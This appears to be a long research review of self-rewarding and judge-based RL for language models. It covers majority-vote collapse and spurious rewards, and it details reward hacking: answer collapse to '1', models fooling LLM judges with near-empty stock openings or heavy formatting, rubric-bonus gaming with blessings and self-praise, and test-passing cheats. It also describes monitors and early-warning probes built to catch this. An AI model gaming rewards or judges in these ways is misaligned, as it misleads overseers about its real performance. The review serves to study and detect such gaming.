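This behaviour maximizes the reward. With many samples, the average reward on a question is close to the probability of the model's most common answer, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always gives the same answer. A model that always writes "1" gets this maximum, as does a model that solves every problem. Always writing "1" is much easier to learn because the model can ignore the question. Hard problems strengthen this incentive because the model's answers to them are scattered, so it can gain a lot of reward from agreement but has little chance of doing so by finding the solution. Longer training on the easier MATH problems also ended in collapse, but later.

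Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Stopping early worked well. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a labelled sample of 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to find it.
- Taking the majority answers once, from the original model, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. With fixed labels, a model that always writes 1 is paid only on problems whose stored answer happens to be 1.
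- Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse through three passes over the data. The researchers could pick these problems without labels, by how often the original model agreed with itself.

On the easy problems, the reward soon settled around 0.9, so there was little to gain from gaming it. Shafayat and colleagues note that collapse could still occur with more training.

### Sharpening, and five ways to collapse

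In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) propose a general explanation for both the gains and the collapse. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training against an answer key.) They argue that rewards based only on the model's own outputs sharpen the preferences it started with.

For majority voting they derive this from the standard training objective, which adds a KL penalty with weight β to keep the model near its current state. If p is the probability of the majority answer now, the best policy for the next round gives that answer the probability

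p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. Actual updates are smaller but go in the same direction. As long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Sharpening can therefore raise accuracy substantially without teaching the model anything new. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and its errors are scattered across many different answers, the right answer is its most common one, and training can raise its accuracy to nearly 100%. But if the other 60% of its answers all share one error, training reduces its accuracy to zero.

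He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 math problems, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident but did not change whether its answer was correct. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

They then compared five rewards on the DAPO problems, after tuning the settings for each. All five eventually lowered accuracy, but in different ways.

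| Reward | What it pays for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of the probabilities of all tokens | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy of the next-token distributions | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |

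The arithmetic of the last three rewards explains their failures. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, while a hundred such tokens have a product of about 0.00003, so multiplying probabilities favors short answers. Averaging the log-probabilities removes this advantage but rewards padding. If ten tokens each have a log-probability of −1, adding 90 repeated tokens with probabilities near 1 raises the average from −1 to about −0.1. Voting depends only on the final answer, so it rewards neither brevity nor padding.

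Majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable combination of settings He and colleagues found. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four confidence rewards on programming problems, with early gains followed by a growing risk of reinforcing wrong solutions. Voting is harder to use on code because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

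#### Small sets of problems

He et al. trained every run for 600 steps but varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more gamed the reward. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

They suggest that a model can make its answers to a few problems agree through small, local changes, whereas training on thousands of new problems pushes it toward a general habit. Shafayat and colleagues add that training on a small set soon runs out of signal, because the model's answers to each problem all come to agree, which makes every advantage zero.

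This makes voting more suitable for test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the correct answers. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, *CoRE* reports an average gain of 20.4 points from training this way with majority voting, and 21.7 with its own reward, which also uses confidence and the relations between solutions. The gain is smaller when compared with simply taking a majority vote from the original model. Shafayat and colleagues found that the trained model's majority answers were only slightly more accurate than the original model's.

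One result is hard to explain as sharpening on individual questions. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers used as labels was right, yet the training had improved the model's accuracy on two separate contest sets.

### The starting model matters more than the reward

If these rewards amplify what a model has already learned, their success should depend on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on math, science and graph puzzles. With 1,024 training problems, majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math, which had been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. A general Qwen model improved on science at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. Training with self-certainty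 as the reward collapsed in every setting.

The last finding seems to conflict with He and colleagues, who rated self-certainty as one of the two most stable rewards. But they tuned the settings for one model and compared the rewards over a single pass through the data, while Rahman and colleagues trained several models for longer.

Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, although Rahman and colleagues had expected the failing models to produce too little variety. Llama instead lacked faithful reasoning, meaning steps that support the final answer, which a language model judged from the text. On math, Llama reached the maximum reward quickly, but many of its right answers came after reasoning that did not justify them, which suggests that it was memorising.

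To test the explanation, they changed the model before reinforcement learning. They trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on worked solutions to 43,500 problems. After that, majority voting produced substantial gains. It did not when they trained the model on the same problems with only the final solutions and no reasoning. The ready-made instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B stayed flat or got worse.

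The experiment supports the idea that success depends on faithful reasoning, though the worked solutions probably taught the model more than faithful reasoning. The solutions also introduced labels indirectly, because the researchers had kept only those with correct final answers.

He and colleagues turn the dependence on the starting model into a test. They train a candidate model with majority voting and note the step at which fewer than 1% of its rewards match those an answer key would give. By then almost every answer is wrong but still earns a point. Among seven models, those that took longer to reach this step also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. The test used less than a fifth of the computation of the full training runs. The researchers say it needs no labels, but they find the step by comparing rewards with true answers, so someone without labels would have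 to detect the collapse another way.

### A guarantee of confidence

The most favourable theory so far comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They study a loop in which each response is rewarded by its log-probability under the current model, and a method like DPO then trains the next model. They ask how often the final model still assigns low probability to its most likely response.

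The answer depends on the starting model through a number κ₀, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the favourite response. If the model gives its favourite a probability of one half on every question, κ₀ is 2; if it gives it 1%, κ₀ is 100. For a single round with n examples, Fu and colleagues prove that in the worst case the failure rate is at least about √(κ₀/n), leaving out a factor for the size of the model class. A hesitant model therefore needs many examples. After T rounds, the share of questions on which the favourite still has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

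(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

where γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up, and c is the lowest probability of a favourite on any question in any round. The second term contains the influence of the starting model and shrinks exponentially with more rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor start.

More rounds can at most halve the bound. By definition, c covers the starting model as well, so κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, and the second term is never larger than the first. The bound is also very loose for long answers. A 1,000-token response in which each token has a probability of 0.95 has a total probability of about 5 × 10⁻²³, so n would have to be around 10²² before the formula ruled anything out.

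The larger limitation is that the theorem does not involve correctness. A model that prefers the wrong answer of 10 cents for the price of the ball satisfies the guarantee by becoming certain of it. The theorem supports the sharpening account and gives conditions under which sharpening is stable, but it implies higher accuracy only where a model's preferred response is right more often than a random sample of its responses.

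### How wrong votes can push the right way

If training only sharpened a model's answers question by question, its accuracy could not exceed that of its original majority answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier test-time experiment in which a model exceeded this limit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on the MATH-500 benchmark were right 66.4% of the time before training and 85.2% afterwards. After training, even its single answers were right more than 66.4% of the time on average.

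The proposed explanation is that each update adds up the changes suggested by a whole batch of questions and applies the sum to one set of parameters. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The outcome therefore depends on whether the errors from many wrong majority answers add up or cancel.

Each question contributes a gradient, the direction in which it would move the parameters. For B gradients of typical length s, with average alignment ρ between pairs, the length of the sum is

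s · √(B · (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

The sum grows as √B when the gradients are unaligned (ρ = 0), but eventually grows as B if they are even slightly aligned. On questions where the majority was right, Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of about 0.022 for true labels. The errors that majority voting introduced were about as unaligned as the gradients of a random reward.

Suppose a batch has 256 questions, every gradient has length 1, and the vote is wrong on 30% of the questions. The true-label gradients add up to a length of about 41, and the 77 errors add up to about 9. With four times as many questions, these lengths are about 155 and 18. The errors are therefore smaller relative to the true-label gradients in a larger batch, even though the share of wrong votes stays the same.

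The researchers checked this on five Qwen and Llama models by computing the updates that different rewards would produce from the same answers. They estimated the cosine between each reward's average update and the average update from true labels, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. For majority voting, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five models. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

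| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True labels, flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| True labels, flipped by answer length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True labels, flipped by answer length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty | not defined | 0.90 |

In the two 20% rows, random mistakes left the direction unchanged, but the same number of mistakes ruined it when they systematically marked the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. (The estimate can slightly exceed 1 through sampling error.) Self-certainty falls short because it favours a certain style of answer on every question, which makes its errors systematic too.

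This explains how He and colleagues' model could improve after training on 32 wrong majority answers. It also fits the collapse to a single answer, since answering 1 to every question is an error in the same direction each time.

The comparison leaves out questions on which every sampled answer was wrong. True labels give no update on these questions, so there is nothing to compare with, but majority voting still rewards the most common wrong answer. In the main model's first batch, the comparison excluded 92 of 256 questions because their sampled answers were all right or all wrong.

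An update in the right direction also doesn't ensure a good result after many updates. When Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps, the accuracy of its majority answers on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true labels. Doubling the batch size did not clearly close the gap, so the difference must come from something other than errors within single steps. Errors in successive steps were slightly aligned and accumulated a little faster than chance would predict. The training was also much shorter than the 400 to 600 steps after which Shafayat and colleagues saw the peak.

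Training on majority votes may not improve a model even when the initial update closely matches the one from true labels. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the two updates had a cosine similarity of 0.997 at the start, yet Rahman and colleagues found that the same model gained nothing from training on majority votes.

The two lines of work also differ on where the votes should come from. Shafayat and colleagues kept training stable, with little downside, by fixing the labels at the start. Wilson and colleagues found that the original model's votes were nearly as accurate as the current model's, but that later in training they reproduced far less of the update that true labels would have given. A designer may have to choose between faster learning and protection against collapse.

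### What a gain proves

Much of the favourable evidence comes from Qwen models, and Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed why that is a problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards, some deliberately useless, and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, which was 49.4% before training.

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote of the original model | 27.1 |
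| Only answers matching a chosen wrong label | 24.1 |
| A coin toss for each answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewarding majority-vote answers improves accuracy by 5.7 points more than rewarding answers by coin toss, which gives the model no information about mathematics. Rewarding true answers improves it by 7.7 points more. The gain from random rewards should also be subtracted from the doubling of accuracy in Self-Rewarded Training, which used the same model, but the size of that gain is unknown in that setting.

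On other model families, the useless rewards mostly had no effect or did harm. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, made significant gains only with true answers. Test-time training with majority votes also often failed outside the Qwen family. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems were newer than the models, true answers worked clearly better than the other rewards even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other rewards changed that model's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

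Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to reason by writing Python code, which it cannot run. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterward, even with useless rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. If these two rates had stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and raising it to 100% would have added 11.5. The increase in code use can therefore explain only part of the 21.4-point gain unless the code also got better.

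Researchers still disagree about how random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while a token at 0.9 can't reach its limit of 1.08 because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore cuts off random increases for rare tokens but not for common ones, so common behaviour becomes more frequent.

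*Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives two rival explanations. The first is contamination. Given the first 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so Qwen had probably seen them in training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that useless rewards then switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The second explanation is that stronger models write fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce by accident, and that the bias from clipping is too small to matter.

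Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, have since found evidence against contamination being the whole explanation. They tested random rewards on versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its original training, using newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Random rewards did little for versions from the early, general stage. But a version from just after the start of the later stage, which used more selective and task-focused data, rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in one run.

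They also replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. A later version of the model still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, it never got above 23%. The training prompts contained no mathematics, so training must have brought out something the model could already do. Part of that may simply be laying out its work and answer in the required form.

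These are the best results among many runs. In the set that produced the 80.0%, the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. Finding the best run requires a test with known correct answers.

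## Another model as judge, and how to see that it is being gamed

Rewards for agreement or confidence reinforce the answer a model is already most likely to give, right or wrong. A separate judge can do better if it has information the model lacks. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained the small model SmolLM2-1.7B with GRPO on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The reward for an answer was the probability assigned to it by a separate, frozen judge model, which had no access to the answer key. The share of correct answers rose from 37.0% to 52.1%.

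The gain depended on the quality of the judge's verdicts. The judge, SanSi, runs its input through the same layers up to eight times, and its verdict can be read after any pass. Early in training, the eight-pass verdict scored an answer that matched the key above one that did not about 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the one-pass verdict. Training on one-pass verdicts left the share of correct answers almost unchanged, at 37.5%.

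A much larger judge that also has the answer key should be safer still. But models have learned to game such judges too.

### A jump from 5% to 95%

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, accidentally found a case of judge gaming. Su was training models to decline unanswerable questions without getting worse at math and general questions, and tried four mixes of rewards on each of four models. For HotpotQA questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the model's answer with the correct one, and the model earned a point if GPT-4o marked it correct. GPT-4o followed OpenAI's long grading instructions for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

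One of the 16 runs trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone. Its judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. On HotpotQA, it rose from about 30% to 95%. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs.

Su then checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% of all the answers contained the reference, compared with 8.0% before training. About 40 of the roughly 47 answers that GPT-4o marked correct did not contain the reference. Su does not explain why this sample gives 31.3% when the training curve had reached 95%.

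Matching words is a crude test, but it is unlikely to have missed 40 correct answers, since before training it marked more answers correct than GPT-4o did. Random variation in the grading was not the cause either, because when Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five more times, it accepted between 32% and 34% of them each time.

The answers from this run stood out for their headings, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 55% of them included a section of invented background, compared with at most 13% in any other run. To test whether the layout was raising the scores, Su had GPT-4o reformat the answers without changing what they said, then had them judged again. Su repeated the test with GPT-5 as the editor.

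| Answers from | Questions | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| The suspicious run | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| The suspicious run | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

The untrained model's marks rose by 7 to 15 points, whereas a judge that ignored layout would have given the same marks each time. The suspicious run lost marks in three of its four comparisons, and Su concludes that the model had already learned in training the layout that GPT-4o rewards most. In the fourth comparison it gained 10 points, which does not fit that explanation.

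The test also assumes that the editor did not change the content. GPT-4o and GPT-5 know many of the answers and might have corrected some of them, and Su does not report how many reformatted answers contained the reference. Even if the editor changed only the format, reformatting raised the untrained model's score by only about half of the gap between 5.3% and 31.3%. The invented background may account for some of the rest.

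Su later replaced the grading instructions with five lines telling the judge to check only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem again in many further runs. That is encouraging, but the old instructions had failed in only one run of 16. The new judge also scores the evaluation, so a model that gamed it slightly would appear to have improved.

### Credit for an almost empty reply

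Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a cruder trick in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, again with reference answers, when the trained model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving the problems and was writing only a stock opening, which the judge kept marking as correct.

They then tested ten replies with no real content on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. None of these replies answers a question, so any that a judge accepts is a false positive.

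| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any reply and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to grade | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to grade, with truncated answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

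The last row shows the results of the repair that Zhao and colleagues propose. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. None of the fragments matched the test replies. The table shows that ordinary training in grading had already removed most of the problem, and adding the fragments removed most of the rest. The repaired judge agreed with human graders about as well as the one trained without fragments.

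Having the judge reason first and taking a vote over five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the 72B judge's average false-positive rate to 50.9% but raised the untrained 7B judge's to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the reply and the reference, worked well on math, cutting the 72B judge's rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. On a set of open-ended questions, where a judge often needs to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

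All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not reward the same replies. A minimum length would block most of these replies, but it would not have blocked the long, well-organised wrong answers in Su's run.

### Quality plus bias plus noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

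score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias is whatever raises the score without making the answer better. In this model, gaming means that the average bias rises during training while true quality stays level or falls. Random noise does little harm, as with mistakes in majority votes. A bias that only some answers trigger is dangerous because training can make those answers more common.

With a real judge, nobody can observe the three parts separately, so Wang and colleagues added a known bias. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A second judge checked for one of four features (particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise), and the reward was the first judge's score plus 0.5 if the feature was present. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health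 questions, and the model gamed the reward in six of the eight runs.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

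An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature appeared more often in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps. Within each task, the model began gaming sooner when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good answers also makes the features that come with them more common, so the model discovers the bonus earlier. If real judges work the same way, a model will first exploit biases toward features that resemble quality, such as a tidy layout. The evidence comes from only six runs of one small model.

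Once gaming began, most features spread quickly. The format was the exception, probably because Qwen3-4B produced it correctly only 66% of the time even when prompted to.

Gaming also lowered scores on separate tests. On an instruction-following benchmark, the model scored 31.7% before training, 33.3% after training without a bonus, and between 23.7% and 27.3% after training in which it gamed a bonus. On health questions, the scores in the same order were 42.8%, 47.4%, and between 36.1% and 44.4%. Two of the three models that gamed a bonus on health questions still ended slightly above their starting point, so a modest improvement does not rule out gaming.

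Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for gaming in the training log. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, counts how often the change occurs, and narrows down when it began. It found the gaming in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed the gaming in three of the six runs. A single answer that ends with a blessing looks harmless, so the problem is visible only as blessings become more frequent across steps. Since all six runs contained gaming, the comparison does not measure false alarms.

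### Watching a run with a second judge

Developers usually don't know which bias to look for, but a second judge can still reveal gaming, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, rewarding each answer by the weighted share of rubric criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as met. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. Claude comes from another company and costs about 20 times as much, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for grading every training answer.

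Two figures summarise the judges' disagreement: the gap between their scores, and the share of over-credited criteria, which the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. In the final answers, Yang and colleagues never found more than 3.1% of criteria that only the stronger judge accepted, so the training judge was the more lenient one in nearly all disagreements.

Gaming shows when the two judges' scores diverge. A gap alone does not show it, because one judge may be stricter. If Claude always scored 20 points lower, the two curves would still rise and fall together. On the medical questions, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter model rose at first. Claude's score then peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On science, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

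A constant difference in strictness between the judges cannot explain this, but it could happen if the stronger judge became stricter as the writing style changed. To check this, Yang and colleagues read the late answers, which were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists. Every late science answer also reached the length limit, so truncation may explain some of the fall. A judge from another family can also miss the same errors as the training judge, as in Zhou's self-judging experiments, and neither judge will detect problems that the rubric leaves out.

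#### Removing part of the rubric at random

Yang and colleagues tried to make the reward harder to game by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

Dropping criteria at random adds noise to training without changing its average direction, but the noise affects some leads more than others. Suppose one answer leads its group by a single criterion worth 4 points, and another leads by four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points. The first lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. An advantage that rests on one trick therefore influences training less consistently. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

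The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Questions | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 | Over-credited, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medical | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropping criteria barely changed the best score but slowed the decline that followed. Someone who can run the second judge would gain more by stopping training at the peak. On science, the peak without dropping criteria was 67.5%, while the later average with dropping was 57.4%. Dropping criteria helps most when nobody knows where the peak is. Each condition had only one run. The best share to drop varied among the smaller models, and in one case dropping half made no difference.

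Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because a trick that satisfies one usually satisfies the others. If three criteria are near-duplicates, dropping each independently with probability one half removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them together removes all three half the time, and this raised Claude's scores further at every model size. The opposite approach, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's answers, scored 27.0% on the medical questions, lower than ordinary training.

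### How much accuracy the reward buys

A developer who has some true answers can compare the reward with accuracy. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, did this for models that answer questions about images. In one experiment on charts, the reward came from a rule that checked only the format of the reply. The reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

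They also divided the gain in accuracy by the gain in reward. This ratio was 0.172 for the format rule, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that also checked the answer. Doubling every reward would halve the ratio, so it can only compare rewards on the same scale or different stretches of one run. If the stronger judge's score replaced accuracy in a run like Yang and colleagues' science experiment, the ratio would turn negative after that score peaked.

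In another measure, Yao and colleagues take only the questions on which the model earned more reward after reinforcement learning than before, and compute the share of its new answers to them that a much larger model classes as gaming. If 30% of all answers are gamed but 45% of those with a higher reward are, the gains are concentrated in the gamed answers. They found this pattern in several runs and conclude that training created new failures. The measure does not quite prove that, because the earlier answers to the same questions may have been just as bad.

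Most of these runs used questions that a model should either answer or refuse for safety reasons. One reward depended only on the structure of the reply and strongly favoured refusing. Larger models gamed it less, with the share of gamed answers falling from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion. But 54.9% of the largest model's answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning.

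A judge can be a better source of reward than a simple rule. Rewarding the 2-billion-parameter model for keywords that described the image raised the share of gamed answers on ambiguous questions from 30.6% to 36.7%. Gaming fell when a language model checked whether the description fitted the image, but that experiment used the chart questions, so the two checks were not tested on the same task.

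### Signs before the gaming shows

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for earlier warnings. They trained models to write programs and based the reward on an incomplete set of tests, which a program could pass in three known ways without solving the problem. They measured real success with a complete set of tests. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

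At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of problems with finished programs. They asked it whether each program solved its problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how a faulty program could still pass. Two other language models scored the replies. The model reached a set level on the first question at about step 27, on the second at step 47 and on the third at step 103. It began cheating frequently, meaning in at least a quarter of its programs, around step 164.

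A combined score gave about 40 steps' warning. It was the share of known cheating programs on which the model did well on all three questions. Among checkpoints that looked safe because fewer than 5% of their programs cheated, those with a high combined score had 37% of programs cheating 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score.

The first sign can also appear without gaming, since a model that gets better at programming should also get better at recognising correct programs. The combined score crossed its warning level at about step 124, after success on the complete tests had peaked, so a developer with a complete set of tests would see trouble about as early without the score. The score is more useful when true success is hard to measure, but it requires a collection of known cheats.

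At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the complete tests. Cheating fell from 40% of programs to 6% within 20 steps, but the combined score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the faulty tests 80 steps later, frequent cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Repairing the reward can therefore suppress cheating even though the model still knows how to cheat, and the combined score can indicate this when the rate of cheating does not.

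Reading only the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems would have missed about a third of the understanding of exploits that direct questions revealed. Because the rewards came from tests, it is unclear whether the same signs appear before a model starts gaming a judge.

### When the accuracy measure misleads

Comparing reward with accuracy works only if the measure of accuracy is sound. Gan and colleagues scored their question-answering model in several ways, and the results differed sharply.

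| Measure | Before training | One-pass judge | Eight-pass judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the answer key | 32.5% | 9.6% | 32.2% |
| Word overlap with the key (F1) | 39.5% | 29.1% | 47.3% |
| Graded correct by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.0% | 37.5% | 52.1% |
| Average length of an answer, in words | 2.6 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

Exact-match accuracy fell sharply with the one-pass judge and did not improve with the eight-pass judge. But training with the one-pass judge mainly changed the form of the answers, which became twice as long. If the key gives a film's title and the model adds the year, exact match counts the answer as wrong.

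The reward partly caused the longer answers. The program that listed candidates for the judge merged answers whose F1 overlap was at least 0.8. A two-word answer and the same answer with one extra word have an overlap of exactly 0.8, so they received the same reward and training did not favor the shorter one.

Claude's grades need checking too, since the false 95% in Su's run also came from a language model. Gan and colleagues confirmed that Claude accepted all 9,144 answers that matched the key exactly and rejected all 499 answers they had moved to the wrong question. When they reworded the instructions, 97.4% of a sample of 500 answers received the same label. They did not test whether extra words sway the grader, as Su's reformatting did, though answers of five or six words can contain little persuasive text. A looser string test supports the grades, since the share of answers that contained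 the correct answer rose from 34.5% before training to about 38% with the one-pass judge.

With the one-pass judge, overall accuracy stayed flat at 37%, but it rose by 11.6 points on questions that follow a chain of facts and fell by 6.8 points on questions that compare two such chains.

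## Rewards for covering a list of facts

A designer can list the points a good answer should contain and have a judge check for each one, rather than grade the answer as a whole. The medical and science rubrics in Yang and colleagues' experiments were lists of this kind. A narrow question, such as whether the answer warns that a drug causes drowsiness, is easier to judge than overall quality. But the resulting reward can be higher for a worse answer, even when the judge answers every question correctly.

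### Why extra text costs nothing

Suppose a training question comes with m points, and point k has a positive weight w_k. The judge sets g_k to 1 if the answer contains the point and to 0 if it does not. The coverage reward is the weighted share of points covered:

R = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a weighted sum like this as the basic form of a rubric reward.

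Adding a sentence cannot remove a point that the answer already contains, so if the judge is consistent, more text either raises the reward or leaves it unchanged. Even a sentence with a 1% chance of matching another point raises the expected reward, whether or not the sentence is true or relevant.

Prohibitions change this. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that gives undesirable features negative weights and pays the answer for avoiding them:

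R = [Σ_(w_k>0) w_k g_k + Σ_(w_k<0) |w_k|(1 − g_k)] / Σ |w_k|

If a list has nine points worth 1 each and one prohibition worth −1, an empty answer scores 0.1, and a sentence that breaks the prohibition lowers the score by 0.1. But the penalty deters only the errors that whoever wrote the list foresaw.

The table compares two answers to a question with ten equally weighted points and no prohibitions. Each useful sentence covers one point.

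| Answer | Points covered | Sentences | Useful sentences | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Long | 9 | 40 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.36 |

The long answer has higher coverage, although 31 of its 40 sentences contribute nothing. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is much lower than the short answer's.

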